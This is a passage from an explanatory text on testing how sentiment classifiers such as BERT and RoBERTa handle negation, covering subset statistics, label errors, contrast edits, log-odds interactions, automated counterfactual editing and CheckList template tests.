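PAIR compared its model's accuracy on sentences with "not" with its accuracy on the whole development set. The whole set includes those same sentences, so this comparison understates any difference. Suppose a classifier scores 80% on the 263 negated sentences and 95% on the other 609. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, so the comparison would show a gap of about 10 points instead of 15. It is better to compare the negated sentences with the rest of the set.

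For two separate groups with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

RoBERTa scores 0.94 on sentences without negation and 0.93 on sentences with it. If these scores were accuracies, the difference would be 1 percentage point, give or take 3.6, so the classifier might be 4.6 points worse on negated sentences or 2.6 points better.

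The drop from 0.95 to 0.86 looks much more reliable, but this depends on the mix of labels. If each group is half positive and half negative, macro F1 is close to accuracy, and the scores correspond to about 8 errors in 166 sentences and 14 in 97. The accuracy gap is then 9.6 points, with an interval from 2 to 17, so it is probably real. But if 78 of the 97 important cases are negative and 19 are positive, 9 errors are enough to lower macro F1 to 0.86, because a few mistakes on 19 positive sentences lower the score for that label a lot. If the other group still has 8 errors, the accuracy gap is only 4.5 points, with an interval from −2 to 11, and could be due to chance.

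The published scores suggest that the labels are uneven. If the 263 negated sentences were split evenly between positive and negative, there would be at least 22 errors, which would give a macro F1 of about 0.92, but Hossain and colleagues report 0.93. They give neither intervals nor the number of positive and negative sentences, so someone would have to count the errors to settle the question. RoBERTa does worse on important negations in their data, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the two scores suggest.

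An uneven mix of labels also complicates the comparison with sentences that have no negation. If 79% of the negated sentences are negative, they include about 208 of the 428 negative sentences, and only 220 of the other 609 sentences, or 36%, are negative. A classifier that always answered "negative" would then score 79% with negation and 36% without, and would seem to handle negation well. Comparing negative sentences that have a negation cue with negative sentences that don't, and doing the same for positive sentences, avoids this problem.

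Testing many subsets raises the risk of a false alarm. LIT shows a model's accuracy on any group of sentences the user selects, so a tester can check "not", "never", "no" and "n't" separately, then long and short sentences, then each label, all in a few minutes. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Subsets that share sentences aren't independent, so the exact figure will vary, but the problem remains. The simplest protection is to choose the cues and groups before looking at any predictions. Another is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% for 20 comparisons. Testers can get ideas from subsets they find by browsing errors, but they need new sentences to test those ideas fairly.

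### Errors in the labels

Some apparent classifier errors are labelling mistakes in the data. Barnes and colleagues found 452 sentences in the five-class SST test set that all four of their classifiers got wrong. They removed 91 of these, about one in five, because the labels were clearly incorrect. Those 91 sentences are 4% of the test set, but the true share of mislabelled sentences could be higher because nobody checked the rest in the same way.

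Later work on other data has found similar problems. de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, asked eight people to examine reviews that several strong classifiers had all misclassified. They found wrong labels in about 16% of those sampled from one set of film reviews and 33% of those sampled from product reviews. Xiao, Zhao and Shu (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding*, argue that many label errors arise because annotators judge a text without knowing what else its author wrote. SST's raters also lacked context, since they saw each sentence without the rest of the review.

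*Working with Label Errors in NLP* estimates that correcting a small share of test labels can raise a measured score by 1% to 2% in many applications. That is as large as the difference between RoBERTa's scores with and without negation. Label errors would matter even more in the group of 97 important negations, where three wrong labels could change accuracy by about three points.

Testers can correct wrong labels by reading the sentences, which is quick for a set this small. But rechecking only the classifier's errors can only raise its score, because each correction turns an error into a success. It also misses any wrong labels that the classifier agreed with. Readers should check all 97 sentences, preferably without seeing the predictions.

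### Using the groups to judge a repair

Researchers can also use the sorted groups to check whether an attempt to improve a classifier's handling of negation has worked. Hossain and Blanco tried to help RoBERTa by giving it each negated sentence along with a paraphrase of it without negation, which they call an affirmative interpretation. For "It is not a bad film", the paraphrase is "It is a good movie".

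They needed many examples to train a program to write such paraphrases, and they got them from translations. They searched 14.6 million pairs of English and Norwegian or Spanish sentences for cases where only one of the two languages used a negation. Translating the Norwegian or Spanish sentence into English then gave two English sentences with roughly the same meaning, one negated and one not. This produced 153,273 pairs. They checked a sample of 100 by hand and found that 78 were correct.

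They trained a language model called T5 to write the paraphrases, using these pairs and a smaller hand-made collection. When their detector finds a cue in a review sentence, the classifier receives both the original sentence and T5's paraphrase. Sentences without a cue go through unchanged.

| Development sentences | RoBERTa, macro F1 × 100 | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Without negation | 94.0 | 94.7 |
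| With negation | 93.0 | 94.8 |
| Unimportant negation | 95.0 | 95.8 |
| Important negation | 86.0 | 89.8 |

The score rose most on important negations, where a successful repair should have its largest effect. It rose by 3.8 points, which Hossain and Blanco report as 4.4% because they divide the gain by the original score of 86.0. The score on all negated sentences rose by only 1.8 points, so separating out the important negations makes the improvement much easier to see.

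A gain of 3.8 points on 97 sentences is a net gain of only three or four sentences. Because both classifiers labelled the same sentences, the comparison should count only those that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. If the paraphrases made no real difference, each of these sentences would be equally likely to favour either classifier. At best, the paraphrases corrected four errors and introduced none, and a split at least that one-sided would happen by chance with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. With six errors corrected and none introduced, the probability would be about 3%. The true split may be less favourable, for example ten errors corrected and six introduced.

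The 0.7-point gain on sentences without negation is also a reason for caution, since the classifier should have received those sentences unchanged. Hossain and Blanco suggest that their cue detector sometimes mistakenly sent such sentences to T5. Alternatively, the two classifiers may differ slightly because they come from separate training runs, which could also explain some of the gain on important negations. Training each version several times from different random starting points would show how much the scores vary by chance.

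The repair may help the whole system handle negation without improving the sentiment classifier itself. Once T5 has turned "not a bad film" into "a good movie", the classifier can get the right answer from the word "good", so T5 has handled much of the negation. T5's paraphrases can also lose part of the meaning, as when "She may not be real, but the laughs are" becomes "She is fictional", which omits the praise.

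Training a classifier on negated sentences can raise its accuracy on similar sentences but lower it on others. In *Lightweight Adaptation of BERT for Negation Sentiment Classification*, Tao and Kamata further trained a BERT classifier on short sentences into which they had automatically inserted "not". Its accuracy rose from 76.0% to 99.75% on 400 other sentences altered by the same rule, but fell from 92.89% to 91.74% on the SST-2 development set. Tao and Kamata describe overall performance as largely unchanged.

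That fall amounts to ten more errors, from 62 to 72. If all ten were among the 263 naturally negated sentences, accuracy on that subset would have dropped by almost four points, and the classifier would have become worse at the negations that reviewers actually write. If they were all among the other 609 sentences, it might not have become any worse at natural negation. Tao and Kamata report only the total, so distinguishing between these cases would require scoring the two groups separately.

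## Editing sentences to see whether the prediction moves correctly

A tester can check how negation affects a classifier's prediction by making a contrast edit, a small change to a sentence with a known effect on the correct label. The classifier labels the sentence before and after the edit, and the tester checks whether the prediction moved as it should. A score on existing sentences doesn't show what the classifier would have predicted without the negation. Tenney and colleagues made two such edits to one sentence. A proper test needs dozens of sentence pairs, readers who confirm the labels, and a criterion that an additive classifier can't meet.

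### Four kinds of edit

A tester can remove a cue, insert one, replace the word it negates, or move it so that it negates something else.

| Edit | Before | After | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | It's not a clever film. | It's a clever film. | Negative becomes positive |
| Insert a cue | It's a dull film. | It's not a dull film. | Log-odds rise; the label may not change |
| Replace the negated word | It's not a clever film. | It's not a dull film. | Log-odds rise |
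| Move the cue | It's not long, and it's funny. | It's long, and it's not funny. | Positive becomes negative |

Removing a negation word should change the label only if the negation determines the sentence's overall sentiment. "It's a dull, ugly film that I will not remember" is still a bad review without the "not", so the prediction should stay negative. A test needs some no-change pairs like this as controls, because otherwise a classifier that changed its answer after every edit would get a perfect score.

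Negating a sentence often takes more than inserting a negation word. Socher and colleagues negated "I liked every single minute of this film" as "I didn't like a single minute of this film". Inserting only "didn't" would have produced "I didn't like every single minute", which someone could say of a film they liked apart from one slow scene.

One edit keeps "not" and replaces the word it negates, as Tenney and colleagues did with "worst". Changing "not clever" to "not dull" should make the prediction more positive, but an additive classifier makes it more negative if it scores "dull" below "clever".

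Moving the negation cue is an even harder test for classifiers that count words. Both sentences about the long, funny film contain exactly the same words, so any classifier that ignores word order must give them the same score. Sentences that allow such a move are uncommon in reviews, so a tester will probably have to write them. *CONDAQA* (2022), a reading-comprehension test about negation, shows one way to do this. Its crowdworkers took Wikipedia passages containing a negation and wrote three new versions of each: a paraphrase, a version in which the negation has a different scope, and a version with an affirmative statement in place of the negated one. The paraphrase is also useful for testing sentiment classifiers, as another edit that should not change the label.

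Recording the type of each edit is useful because a model that does well on one type may do worse on another. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) trained a model on word replacements to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model labelled 79.7% of new word replacements correctly, but only 66.0% of edits that involved negation.

### Checking the edited sentences

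The person who writes an edit knows its intended label, so someone else should confirm it. A simple procedure is to shuffle all the sentences, so that nobody sees the two versions side by side, and have at least two readers label each one as positive, negative or unclear. The tester keeps the pairs on which the readers agree with the intended labels and reports how many were dropped.

Readers will disagree about some edits. In a 2025 study of edits written by language models, pairs of readers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, which is only moderate agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

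Readers should also reject sentences that no reviewer would write. A classifier's mistake on garbled text is weak evidence of how it handles negation, because the garbling may have caused the mistake. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) quotes "racism was best" from the output of an automatic editor that makes minimal changes. Deleting a negation cue by hand can also produce an unnatural sentence. Removing "n't" from "The film doesn't have any charm" leaves "The film does have any charm", so the person editing has to change "any" to "some" or drop it.

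Some edits produce a fluent sentence with no clear two-class label, such as "It's not a dull film". One reasonable option is to leave such pairs out. *KOBEST* (2022), a set of Korean language tests, includes sentiment sentences reversed partly by adding or removing negation words, and uses only those whose label clearly switched. Another is to keep the pairs but require only that the log-odds move in the right direction. Leaving them out makes scoring simpler, but it removes many negated criticisms, which an additive classifier gets wrong. Keeping them is usually better for a test of negation.

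### Scoring the pairs

Three measures are in common use. Write *f* for the log-odds.

- The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the two sentences different labels.
- The direction score is the share of pairs in which *f*(edited) − *f*(original) has the expected sign.
- Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which both labels are correct.

Pair accuracy comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They call it contrast consistency and apply it to groups of any size. If an original sentence has four edited versions, the group counts as correct only if the classifier gets all five sentences right.

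Pair accuracy is stricter than ordinary accuracy. If the correct labels in each pair are opposite, a classifier that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 50% but a pair accuracy of 0%. One that guesses at random has a pair accuracy of 25% and a flip rate of 50%.

A high flip rate can be misleading. A pair counts as a success even when both labels are wrong, as when a classifier calls "clever" negative and "not clever" positive. Flips on edits that shouldn't have changed the label also raise the rate, unless the tester scores those pairs separately.

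The mix of sentences causes a bigger problem, which neither of the other measures fixes. Reviewers negate praise far more often than criticism. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) found that in unfavourable peer reviews of research papers, negations came before positive words about 20 times as often as before negative ones. Suppose a tester makes 100 pairs by deleting "not" from real sentences, and 80 of them contain negated praise, such as "not clever". The other 20 contain negated criticism that readers agree is favourable. An additive classifier that gives "not" a weight of −3 will get all 80 pairs with negated praise right if the words of praise have weights between 0 and 3. It will get the other 20 wrong, because deleting "not" always raises the sentence's score, and in these pairs the score should fall.

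The classifier scores a respectable 80% on flip rate, direction score and pair accuracy, even though it can't use "not" to change the effect of any other word. Scoring negated praise and negated criticism separately reveals the problem, because the classifier gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

### Four sentences and an interaction

The direct way to find out whether "not" changes the effect of the word it negates is to test two opposite words, each with and without "not". For the gangster film, the four sentences call it "the ultimate", "not the ultimate", "the worst" and "not the worst" depression-era gangster movie. If *f*(not, worst) is the log-odds of the sentence with "not the worst", and so on, the interaction is

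*I* = [*f*(not, worst) − *f*(worst)] − [*f*(not, ultimate) − *f*(ultimate)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding "not" to the "worst" sentence, and the second is its effect on the "ultimate" sentence. If "not" changes both scores by the same amount, the interaction is zero. If it raises the score of the "worst" sentence and lowers the score of the "ultimate" sentence, the interaction is positive.

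For an additive classifier, each bracket equals the weight of "not", since everything else cancels. With the earlier weights of −3 for "not", −4 for "worst" and +2 for "ultimate":

*I* = [−7 − (−4)] − [−1 − 2] = −3 − (−3) = 0

No choice of weights changes this result. Now take an invented classifier that reverses polarity, so that "not" turns −4 into +4 and +2 into −2:

*I* = [4 − (−4)] − [−2 − 2] = 8 − (−4) = 12

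The next table adds three more invented classifiers. One ignores "not", and one shifts each score by 3 towards the opposite pole. The last is additive, except that its scores can't fall below −5.

| Classifier | Effect of "not" on "worst" | Effect of "not" on "ultimate" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores negation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Additive, with a floor at −5 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
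| Shifts by 3 | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Reverses | +8 | −4 | 12 |

The shifting classifier gives "not the worst" a score of −1, so it would fail a flip test even though it handles "not" sensibly. The interaction avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the decision boundary is. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether "not the worst" is praise.

The classifier with a floor shows why the interaction alone isn't enough. It treats "not" as a bad word everywhere, but "worst" already scores so close to the floor that "not" can't lower the score by the full 3 points. This makes the interaction positive even though the classifier doesn't handle negation. Real classifiers could behave similarly, since their log-odds tend to level off for very negative text. A tester should report the effect of "not" on each word as well as the interaction, and check that the effect is positive for the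 bad word and negative for the good one.

The calculation has to use log-odds, because probabilities can produce an interaction where there is none. For the plain additive classifier, the probabilities of "positive" are 0.001 for "not the worst", 0.018 for "the worst", 0.269 for "not the ultimate" and 0.881 for "the ultimate". With these values, the formula gives an interaction of about 0.59, more than half the probability scale. The softmax function causes this by squeezing low scores together, so "not" can hardly reduce a probability that is already 0.018.

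One group of four sentences isn't much evidence, since a memorised phrase could also produce a positive interaction. A tester should repeat the design in many sentences and with many pairs of words, including some that rarely follow "not", such as "sluggish" and "luminous". Bootstrapping over whole groups of four gives a confidence interval for the average interaction. If the average is clearly positive for the words that rarely follow "not", memorised phrases are an unlikely explanation.

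### The negation test in the treebank paper

Socher and colleagues tested negated praise and negated criticism separately, with a different standard for each.

One test of negated praise used 21 positive sentences and their negations. In one pair, "Roger Dodger is one of the most compelling variations on this theme" was changed to "one of the least compelling". A model succeeded on a pair if it classified the original as positive and the negation as negative.

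The test for negated criticism used negative sentences and their negations, such as "It's just incredibly dull" and "It's definitely not dull". Because "not terrible" doesn't necessarily mean "good", a model succeeded if it scored the negated sentence as less negative than the original. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, but the reported percentages are consistent with 11 pairs or a multiple of 11.

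| Model | Negated praise: correct reversals | Negated criticism: moves in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with word pairs | 19.0% | 27.3% |
| Recursive network | 33.3% | 45.5% |
| Recursive network with a matrix for each word | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| Recursive tensor network | 71.4% | 81.8% |

The tensor network, the paper's main contribution, has extra terms that multiply the vectors of two neighbouring phrases together, so one phrase can directly change the effect of the other. The Naive Bayes baseline counts pairs of adjacent words as well as single words, so it can store "not good" as a unit, but this didn't help much with new sentences.

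The test separated these two models far better than overall accuracy did. On ordinary full sentences with two classes, the baseline scored 83.1%, only 2.3 points behind the other model, but the gap on negated praise was 52 points.

Testing both negated praise and negated criticism also exposed models that had only learned to make negated sentences less positive. Socher and colleagues measured the average change in each model's positive response. For negated praise, the response of one of the three simpler models fell by 0.5, close to the tensor network's drop of 0.57. For negated criticism, the response should have risen, but none of the simpler models changed by more than 0.01, while the tensor network's response rose by 0.35.

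The test was small, however. The tensor network's 71.4% is 15 of 21 pairs, with a 95% Wilson interval of 50% to 86%. The standard for negated criticism was also easy to meet, because a model whose response moved at random would succeed half the time. Only the tensor network did better than that. If there were 11 such pairs, it got nine right, and guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

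Some pairs also change more than the negation. "It's definitely not dull" drops "incredibly" as well as adding "not", so a model could rate it less negatively because the criticism is less emphatic.

### Edited film reviews

Later projects made much larger sets of edited text, but few of the edits isolate negation. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowdworkers to rewrite 2,500 film reviews from IMDb. These reviews are longer than SST sentences, often a paragraph or more. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Each review went to two workers, and a revision took about five minutes.

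Kaushik and colleagues read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They kept 2,440 pairs and set aside 488 of them for testing. When two workers edited the same review, their edits overlapped by only 25.5% on average, so there was rarely one obvious way to reverse its sentiment.

They trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, and then on the same reviews together with their revisions. The support vector machine (SVM) in the table is a linear classifier, so like Naive Bayes, it essentially adds up a weight for each word.

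| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Originals | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| SVM | Originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| BERT | Originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Naive Bayes | Originals and revisions | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| SVM | Originals and revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | Originals and revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The additive classifiers trained on originals did no better than guessing on the revisions. The lower half of the table suggests that this was mainly because they had learned irrelevant clues, rather than because they couldn't handle negation. After training on both kinds of review, Naive Bayes labelled 91.2% of the revisions correctly, even though it still had no way of combining "not" with another word. In the original reviews, "horror" went with negative labels and "romantic" with positive ones. The editors had no reason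 to change those words, so in the revisions they went with the opposite labels.

Kaushik and colleagues list eight common types of edit in the revised reviews, including replacing adjectives, hinting at sarcasm and changing the star rating. Negation isn't one of the eight, although it appears in some of the examples. A classifier can therefore do very well on these revisions without handling negation.

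Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, counted the edits by comparing the added and deleted words with word lists. They found that 75% of the revised reviews added or deleted a negation word, and 98% added or deleted a word from a list of positive and negative terms. At most 2% of the revisions therefore changed a negation and left the listed sentiment words alone, or about ten reviews in a test set of 488. This figure is approximate because the method sorts some edits incorrectly. In a check of 100 pairs from this and two other datasets, 89 were sorted correctly.

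Gardner and colleagues had researchers rewrite the same 488 test reviews and 100 others. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking the new versions. Gardner and colleagues call the result a contrast set, and made similar sets for nine other language tasks. They wanted to test a classifier close to the point where the correct label changes, since ordinary test data often contain the same accidental clues as the training data. The edits were written without looking at a model's predictions, because an editor who sees them may write sentences that are especially easy or hard for that model.

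BERT labelled 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the rewritten reviews correctly, and its pair accuracy was 77.8%. People who hadn't written the edits scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on rewritten reviews. The rewritten reviews weren't harder for people, so bad editing doesn't explain why BERT did worse on them.

These three figures also show that BERT's typical mistake was to miss the change in meaning. It was wrong on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the rewritten reviews. These add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs in which it made at least one mistake, so it must have got both versions wrong in almost no pairs. In nearly every failed pair, then, it gave the same label to two reviews with opposite meanings.

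Gardner and colleagues don't count the edits that involve negation. In one of their examples, "It is really the weakest part of the movie" becomes "It is not the weakest part of the movie". But in the same review, "the greatest film I saw in 2002" becomes "the most horrendous film", and a classifier could predict the new label from that phrase alone. To test negation with either set of reviews, someone would have to pick out the few pairs that change only a negation cue, or undo the other edits.

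### Edited sentences or new ones?

One objection to editing sentences is that the results are artificial, and that the time would be better spent collecting and labelling new reviews. In *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, Schmaltz (2021) reports artefacts in the rewritten reviews from both projects, meaning patterns that come from how people edited rather than how reviewers write. He suggests comparing a prediction with similar training examples as a possible alternative to rewriting.

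Kaushik and colleagues' results support part of the objection. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. A linear classifier trained only on revisions labelled 91.2% of other revisions correctly, but only 58.3% of originals. The editors seem to have used a narrower range of words than real reviewers do. Accuracy on edited text is therefore a poor estimate of how often a classifier will be right in use.

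Gardner and colleagues reply that new data collected in the same way will contain the same biases as the old. This reply is convincing for negation. Perhaps 20 of the 872 sentences in the SST-2 development set are favourable and contain an important negation. At that rate, a tester would need to label more than 4,000 new sentences to find 100 like them, whereas writing 100 by hand takes a day or two. Even in a large collection, reviews almost never come in groups of four that differ only in "not" and one adjective, so a tester can't use them to measure how the two interact.

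Natural sentences are better for estimating how often a classifier gets negation wrong in real reviews, while edited sentences are better for finding out why. Gardner and colleagues point out that edits can show that a classifier gets something wrong but can't prove that it always gets it right, because nobody can test every possible edit.

### Edits written by programs

Writing edits by hand is slow, so researchers have built many programs to do it. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) used a rule-based tool to negate sentences from online reviews and other sources. Other programs search for words that change a classifier's prediction, or prompt a language model to rewrite the text.

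Published success rates for sentence-editing methods are easy to misread because "valid" has two meanings. Research on explaining classifiers counts an edit as valid if it changes the classifier's prediction, but in a negation test, a valid edit must change the correct label, whatever the classifier predicts.

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, used the first meaning. They ran five programs on 1,000 SST-2 sentences and measured how often the edits changed a BERT classifier's prediction.

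| Program | Method | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Searches for the words with most influence on the classifier | 63% |
| CLOSS | The same, but limited to words that suit the context | 96% |
| Polyjuice, set to "negation" | A small language model trained on pairs of edited sentences | 35% |
| FIZLE, direct | Asks GPT-4-Turbo for a minimal rewrite | 88% |
| FIZLE, guided | Asks GPT-4-Turbo to find important words first | 85% |

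None of these figures measures how well the classifier handles negation. Polyjuice was the only program set to negate, and its 35% could mean that the classifier missed many negations or that Polyjuice often failed to produce one. CLOSS reached 96% because it uses the classifier's internal calculations to find words that will change the prediction, whether or not a reader would agree that the sentiment has changed. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021), which introduced CLOSS, shows it making a clever edit to the negated word, from "does not have highs and lows" to "does not lack highs and lows". It also shows CLOSS changing "I loved this mini series" to the nonsensical "I lovedoo mini series".

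Newer programs have raised the flip rate by trying again after each failure. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a language model rewrite an IMDb review, then checked whether BERT's prediction had changed. If it hadn't, the language model received feedback, such as BERT's confidence or the words that mattered most to its prediction, and tried again. Earlier methods changed the prediction in 58.5% to 92.4% of cases, depending on the method and the language model. With repeated attempts, the rate was 96.4% to 100%. The resulting edits are useful for explaining BERT's predictions, but using them to test BERT would be circular, because the program discards every edit that doesn't change the prediction, including correct edits that BERT got wrong.

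Human readers give much lower figures for the second meaning. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models rewrite SST-2 sentences using two methods, then asked 90 people to label samples of the results, with 45 edits for each combination of model and method. The readers confirmed that the sentiment had changed in 42% to 73% of the edits, depending on the combination, and in 58% on average.

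Checking the edits with a classifier instead of people doesn't solve the problem. In nine of the ten combinations, a BERT classifier trained on SST-2 changed its label for more edits than readers confirmed as real changes. In the worst case, it changed its label for 79% of the edits, while readers saw a real change in only 42%. (The paper describes its table of differences as classifier minus human, but that would put some rates above 100%, so the table must show human minus classifier.) If the 45 edits are typical, BERT wrongly changed its label in at least 37% of the pairs, and a flip test would count all of those mistakes as successes.

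The language models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably write better edits. But checking the edits still made a large difference in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026). The paper uses reviews that discuss several features of a product, where an edit should reverse the opinion of one feature and leave the others unchanged. Swapping words from a list of opposites changed the predicted sentiment in 76.4% of cases, but 46.7% of the edits contradicted themselves, as when "The trackpad is nice and smooth" became "The trackpad is poor and smooth". The paper's own method rewrites the whole phrase, repairs the grammar and filters out bad candidates. It raised the rate of successful changes to 92.4% and cut contradictions to 4.6%, after discarding about three in ten candidates. The 92.4% again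 depends on a classifier's judgement.

They then tested four classifiers on the edited reviews. The best was right on 87.2% of the original test items but changed its prediction for the edited feature only 72.1% of the time. This shows that classifiers still missed small changes in meaning in 2026, but it isn't a measure of negation, because the edits reverse opinions in general.

The most practical way to build a negation test is to divide the work among a language model, a simple program and people. The model writes many candidate pairs, and the program compares each pair word by word and rejects any that differ by more than the cue and the changes grammar requires. People then label the remaining sentences without seeing the tested classifier's predictions. If readers confirm 58% of these candidates, as in the 2025 study, about 125 will yield 72 good pairs. A classifier would have to get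 all 72 right to show an accuracy of at least 95%.

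## Testing with sentences built from templates

Seventy-two good pairs can test one kind of negation, but a tester might want separate results for many kinds, such as "not poor", a "not" that comes several words before the adjective, and a negation at the end of the sentence. Reviews contain too few examples of each. The SST-2 development set has only 97 important negations, so a particular pattern may occur once or never. Testers can get enough examples from templates, which are sentences with slots that a program fills from word lists. A person has to decide the correct label only once for all the sentences made from a template.

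In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a procedure and free program for testing language models this way. They took the idea from software engineering, where testers check each function of a program by comparing its inputs and outputs, without looking at the code. A CheckList user lists the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation or typing errors, and writes tests for each one. The negation tests are short, easy sentences with known labels. CheckList can also alter existing text and check how the prediction changes, much as contrast edits do.

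### Building and scoring a template

One CheckList template is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." A version for film reviews could use these lists:

- NEGATION: didn't, don't, can't say I, wouldn't say I
- POS_VERB: love, like, enjoy, admire, appreciate
- THING: plot, script, acting, music, ending, dialogue, camerawork, cast

The program makes every combination, which gives 4 × 5 × 8 = 160 sentences, from "I didn't love the plot" to "I wouldn't say I appreciate the cast". The classifier should label all of them negative. The failure rate is the number it gets wrong divided by 160.

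A failure rate of 25% means 40 errors, which could be scattered across the set or all come from one phrase. "Can't say I" appears in exactly 40 sentences, so a classifier that failed on all of those and no others would also have a 25% failure rate. Counting errors separately for each word or phrase in each slot distinguishes the two cases.

CheckList can suggest words for a slot by asking RoBERTa to fill a blank. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", so someone has to sort them by sentiment. In the program's code repository, *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the suggested replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie" include "bad" and "terrible". One unsorted verb in the film template would give 32 sentences the wrong label. A grammatical error can also repeat across many sentences, and K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) point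 out in *Multilingual CheckList* that a model may fail on a sentence because it is ungrammatical. Reading a few dozen of the finished sentences catches most of these mistakes.

### Results for BERT and RoBERTa

Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned the base-size versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, where the models were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate. The researchers then ran four negation tests with sentences about air travel.

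| Test | Example | Expected label | BERT failure rate | RoBERTa failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism | The food is not poor. | Positive or neutral | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Criticism negated at the end | I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | Positive or neutral | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negated praise, with neutral words in between | I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | Negative | 74.0% | 30.2% |
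| Negated neutral statement | This aircraft is not private. | Neutral | 98.4% | 95.4% |

This problem did not show up in the classifiers' accuracy on natural sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues found negation in about 18% of the SST-2 development sentences, and the two classifiers labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of those sentences correctly.

BERT failed more often when the negation cue was far from the sentiment word. It failed on only 13.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor". An additive classifier with negative weights for "not" and "poor" would fail on almost all of them, so BERT was probably combining the two words in some non-additive way. When the cue was further away, BERT usually followed the sentiment word. It rated "awful, but it wasn't" as negative and failed to rate "I wouldn't say … great" as negative. A classifier that treated every cue as a negative word would tend to rate the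 second kind as negative, which is correct. BERT's failure on both kinds suggests that it often ignored distant cues.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft's service failed on 18.8% of the negated criticisms, Google's on 54.2% and Amazon's on 29.4%. All three failed on at least 90% of the sentences in the second and third tests. The two SST-2 classifiers did better on all three tests, even though they were trained on film reviews and the companies advertised their services for social media. The services have had years of updates since, so these figures are only of historical interest.

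### Neutral statements and two-class classifiers

The last row of the table looks like the worst result, but it says little about negation. CheckList expects a classifier to choose between negative, neutral and positive, and an SST-2 classifier has no neutral label. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between 1/3 and 2/3. In log-odds, the limits are

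ln((1/3)/(2/3)) = −ln 2 ≈ −0.69 and ln((2/3)/(1/3)) = ln 2 ≈ +0.69

This range is narrow for a fine-tuned classifier. The SST-2 fragment about parental units received log-odds of about −6.2, though it hardly expresses an opinion. Training on two classes rewards confident answers and includes no neutral examples, so it doesn't teach the classifier to give neutral statements log-odds near zero.

A separate test confirms this. It uses plain neutral statements, such as "The company is Australian", and so works as a control.

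| System | Failure rate on plain neutral statements | Failure rate on negated neutral statements |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Google | 7.6% | 39.6% |
| Amazon | 4.8% | 74.2% |
| BERT, trained on SST-2 | 94.6% | 98.4% |
| RoBERTa, trained on SST-2 | 81.8% | 95.4% |

BERT failed on nearly all neutral statements even when they contained no negation, so adding "not" could hardly raise its failure rate. The commercial services could output "neutral" and mostly did for statements without negation, but not for negated ones, so the test did expose a problem with negation in those services.

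Including the test with neutral statements raises RoBERTa's mean failure rate on negation from 13% over the other three tests to 34% over all four. K and colleagues report a single figure for negation in English, 48.16%, for a multilingual model fine-tuned on SST-2 and tested with CheckList's templates. Without a breakdown, readers can't tell how much of that figure comes from neutral statements.

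The band also changes the score needed to pass the other tests. "Not poor" passes with log-odds of −0.5 and fails with −1, although either score could reasonably represent faint approval. Reporting the log-odds with and without the negation avoids the need for a band.

Adding SST's neutral sentences to the training data would help less than one might expect. For *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) had five people relabel each sentence in the SST development set. Of the 229 sentences labeled neutral in SST, a majority found no sentiment in only 44. Majorities judged 64 positive, 57 negative and 39 mixed, and the other 25 had no majority. A classifier trained on SST's labels would learn to apply "neutral" to positive, negative and mixed sentences too.

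### Why thousands of cases can be weak evidence

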